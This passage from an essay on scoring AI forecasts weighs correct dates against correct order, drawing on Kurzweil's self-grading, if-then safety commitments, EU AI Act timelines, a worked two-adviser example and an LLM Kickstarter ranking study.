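The full list of verdicts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) shows roughly how much the rule matters. Eight of the 23 misses have a verdict containing the word "yet". The authors also attribute the chip and ASML misses to timing, though those verdicts don't contain the word. If all ten eventually came true and received full credit, the hit rate would rise from 48% to 62%, but 13 misses would remain.

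The case for requiring correct dates is that a deadline makes a prediction risky. It takes little insight to say that chips will someday matter in a trade dispute, and much more to say that they will by next October. Forgiving a late prediction can also hide a wrong order. The ASML prediction was due in 2022. A prediction made a year later, and due in 2023, was that a technology giant would invest over $1 billion in an AI company of a certain kind. Microsoft made such an investment in January 2023, long before ASML approached $500 billion, so the two events came in the reverse of the predicted order.

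The main objection to one-year deadlines is that they treat a prediction that comes true a month late the same as one that never comes true. All four misses from 2018 have the verdict "Did not happen", including the chip prediction, which came true within about four years. Another of the four was that a European, Japanese or other OECD government would block the sale of a leading machine learning company to a US or Chinese buyer.

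The paper's scoring also gives half credit to a prediction that gets an event right but its size wrong, or a trend right but the company wrong. It doesn't give half credit when the right event comes late, even though a date is, in principle, just another condition that a prediction can narrowly miss.

On the day of the deadline, a grader can't tell whether an event that hasn't happened is late or will never happen. The grader can keep the original verdict and add the event's date if it later happens, so that readers can calculate the forecast's error in years.

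Kurzweil used a more generous rule, counting predictions as "essentially correct" if he thought they were only a few years away. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) lists 115 of 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and another 12 as essentially correct, which raises the total from 78% to 86%. In an earlier tally of 108 predictions, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces, he rated 13 as essentially correct and listed two more as "10 years off".

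Kurzweil argues that the book specified decades, not years. That defence would be fair if he had said beforehand how wide the window was. But credit for lateness adds only eight percentage points to his score, too little to explain why the outside assessment found only about half of the predictions right. Generous readings probably explain more of the gap between the two scores. For example, he counts iPods worn as pins as computers embedded in jewellery.

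### Plans triggered by events

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes plans that seem to need no dates. An *if-then commitment* is a promise that if an AI model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place. In the main example, the capability is guiding a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and must store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer waits. People can accept this commitment whether they expect the capability next year or in 30 years.

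The plan still depends on order in two places. First, the warning has to come before the danger. Developers mostly arrange this by using tests that are easier than the dangerous task, such as answering biology questions, which makes the two events close to a forced pair. Second, the safeguards have to be ready before the capability arrives. If they take 18 months to build and the tests give six months' warning, the developer must either hold the model back for a year or start work a year before the warning. To start early, it needs to forecast when the capability will arrive. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that companies make this forecast and staff their safety teams to be ready by then.

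A promise to pause until safeguards are ready ensures that they come before the models that need them, whatever the dates turn out to be. Anthropic's 2023 policy included such a promise, though with an escape clause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that it would fall behind if it paused and its competitors didn't. Without a pause, the safeguards will be ready in time only if the company starts early enough, so accurate dates matter more than before. The new policy adds a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals for the coming months and years.

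The trigger can also be hard to recognise. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In unclear cases the company has put the safeguards in place as a precaution. It had also hoped that governments would act as models reached the thresholds, but says they have moved slowly.

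### Laws and lead times

Laws take so long to draft and apply that a legislature can't wait for a triggering event before it starts. If it wants rules in force when a milestone arrives, it needs a usable date several years in advance. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the amended timetable in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses such as employment and policing apply from December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products apply from August 2028. The wait from adoption is about three and a half to four years, not counting the time it took to draft the law.

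Postponing the rules was much faster than making them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the Commission's proposal to November 2025, and the amendment took effect about eight months later, in July 2026. The postponement was meant to allow time for technical standards, so it is not evidence of whether AI developed more slowly than expected. But such a quick postponement suggests that a government can correct a date that is too early more easily than one that is too late.

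### Two advisers

Ann and Ben now advise on the same five milestones, which arrive in years 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Each milestone needs its own protection. The harm from bad advice is the number of years each milestone goes without its protection after it arrives, added up over all five.

| Plan | Following Ann | Following Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Each arrival triggers work on the next safeguard (1 year each) | 0 | 2 |
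| Build safeguards without a break (2 years each) | 0 | 4 |
| Build safeguards without a break (3 years each) | 15 | 1 |
| Pass a law for each milestone (3 years each) | 14 | 4 |

In the first plan, the company following Ben builds the safeguard for B first. A arrives in year 2 with no safeguard in place, and the company needs a year to catch up. The same happens with C and D. Ann's dates are far worse than Ben's, but the company never uses them.

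The second and third plans are about which safeguard to build first. The company has one team and hires a second if the adviser's dates show that one can't keep up. When each safeguard takes two years, one team is just enough, and only the order matters. When each takes three years, one team finishes in years 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. That seems fast enough under Ann's dates of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, so the company doesn't hire a second team, and every safeguard is late. Under Ben's dates, the company sees immediately that it needs a second team. The two teams build A and B at the same time, then C and D, so Ben's mistakes about the order no longer matter, and only A is late, by a year.

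In the fourth plan, the government starts each law three years before the predicted date, or when its milestone arrives if that is sooner. Ann's dates are so late that the government starts four of the five laws only when their milestones arrive. Ben's advice leads to four unprotected years and to two laws that take effect early, by a combined three years.

Ann's advice on laws improves greatly if the government corrects her pace early enough. If it halves her remaining waits as soon as A arrives, the loss falls from 14 years to 3, slightly better than Ben's. If it waits for B to confirm the pattern, the loss is 6 years. Correcting at A therefore helps more, but the government has less evidence for it then, because Ben also gave A four years and A's early arrival alone doesn't show whose remaining waits need halving.

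### A case where ranking was the task

Some decisions depend only on order. An investor who can fund only a few projects can choose well by knowing which will do best, without knowing how much each will raise. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested this kind of prediction with 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models and people read the same anonymous summaries and predicted which projects would raise the most. The researchers posted the predictions in a public archive before the results were known.

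They used Spearman's rho as the main score because it ignores the amounts and penalises large ranking mistakes more than small ones. The best model scored 0.74 and put about 79% of pairs in the right order. The best of three investors with business-school training scored 0.45, with 67% of pairs right. The combined ranking from 346 managers scored 0.19. These figures are imprecise because there were just 30 projects, and the gap between the best model and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

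The managers did much better on a measure closer to what an investor wants. Their five favourite projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, while the best investor's five raised 50%. The projects raised between $10 and about $482,000, so finding the few big successes mattered far more than ordering the rest. The managers had made most of their mistakes among the mediocre projects.

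So even when the task is ranking, the usual rank scores can favour the wrong adviser. AI milestones also differ greatly in importance. If a forecast is meant to help people prepare for AI that can help make biological weapons, a grader should check whether the forecaster ranked that milestone correctly, because a good average over all pairs could hide a serious mistake about it.

### Rules that limit hindsight

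A grader giving credit for order should choose which pairs of events count before seeing any results. The list should leave out pairs that can only happen in one order and focus on those whose order would affect someone's decisions. Kickstarter forecasters could not reinterpret their predictions later because the full rankings were already public. The State of AI Report similarly keeps each prediction's original wording and publishes a reason for every verdict, which is especially important because its authors grade their own predictions.

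The order score and the date score should appear side by side, because a reader planning a law needs to know whether the forecaster got the order right, the dates right, or both.

The grader should fix any multiplier before looking at later milestones, apply it to the whole list and publish the new dates. For example, someone who thinks Kurzweil's predictions were ten years early should expect the world of 2029 to match his predictions for 2019. Someone who thinks progress is half as fast as he assumed should expect it to match what he would have predicted for 2014, since the 30 years from 1999 to 2029 would cover 15 years of progress. If both record these expectations now, a check in 2029 can count against either of them.

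The grader should also set a limit on lateness in advance, such as twice the predicted wait, after which a prediction counts as wrong even if the event eventually happens. If someone changes the multiplier, they should earn credit for the new one only on milestones that arrive after the change. Under these rules, Ann gets full marks for order and poor marks for her original dates. A reader who announced in year 4 that her remaining waits should be halved gets credit for dating C, D and E correctly, while one who noticed the pattern in year 10 gets none.
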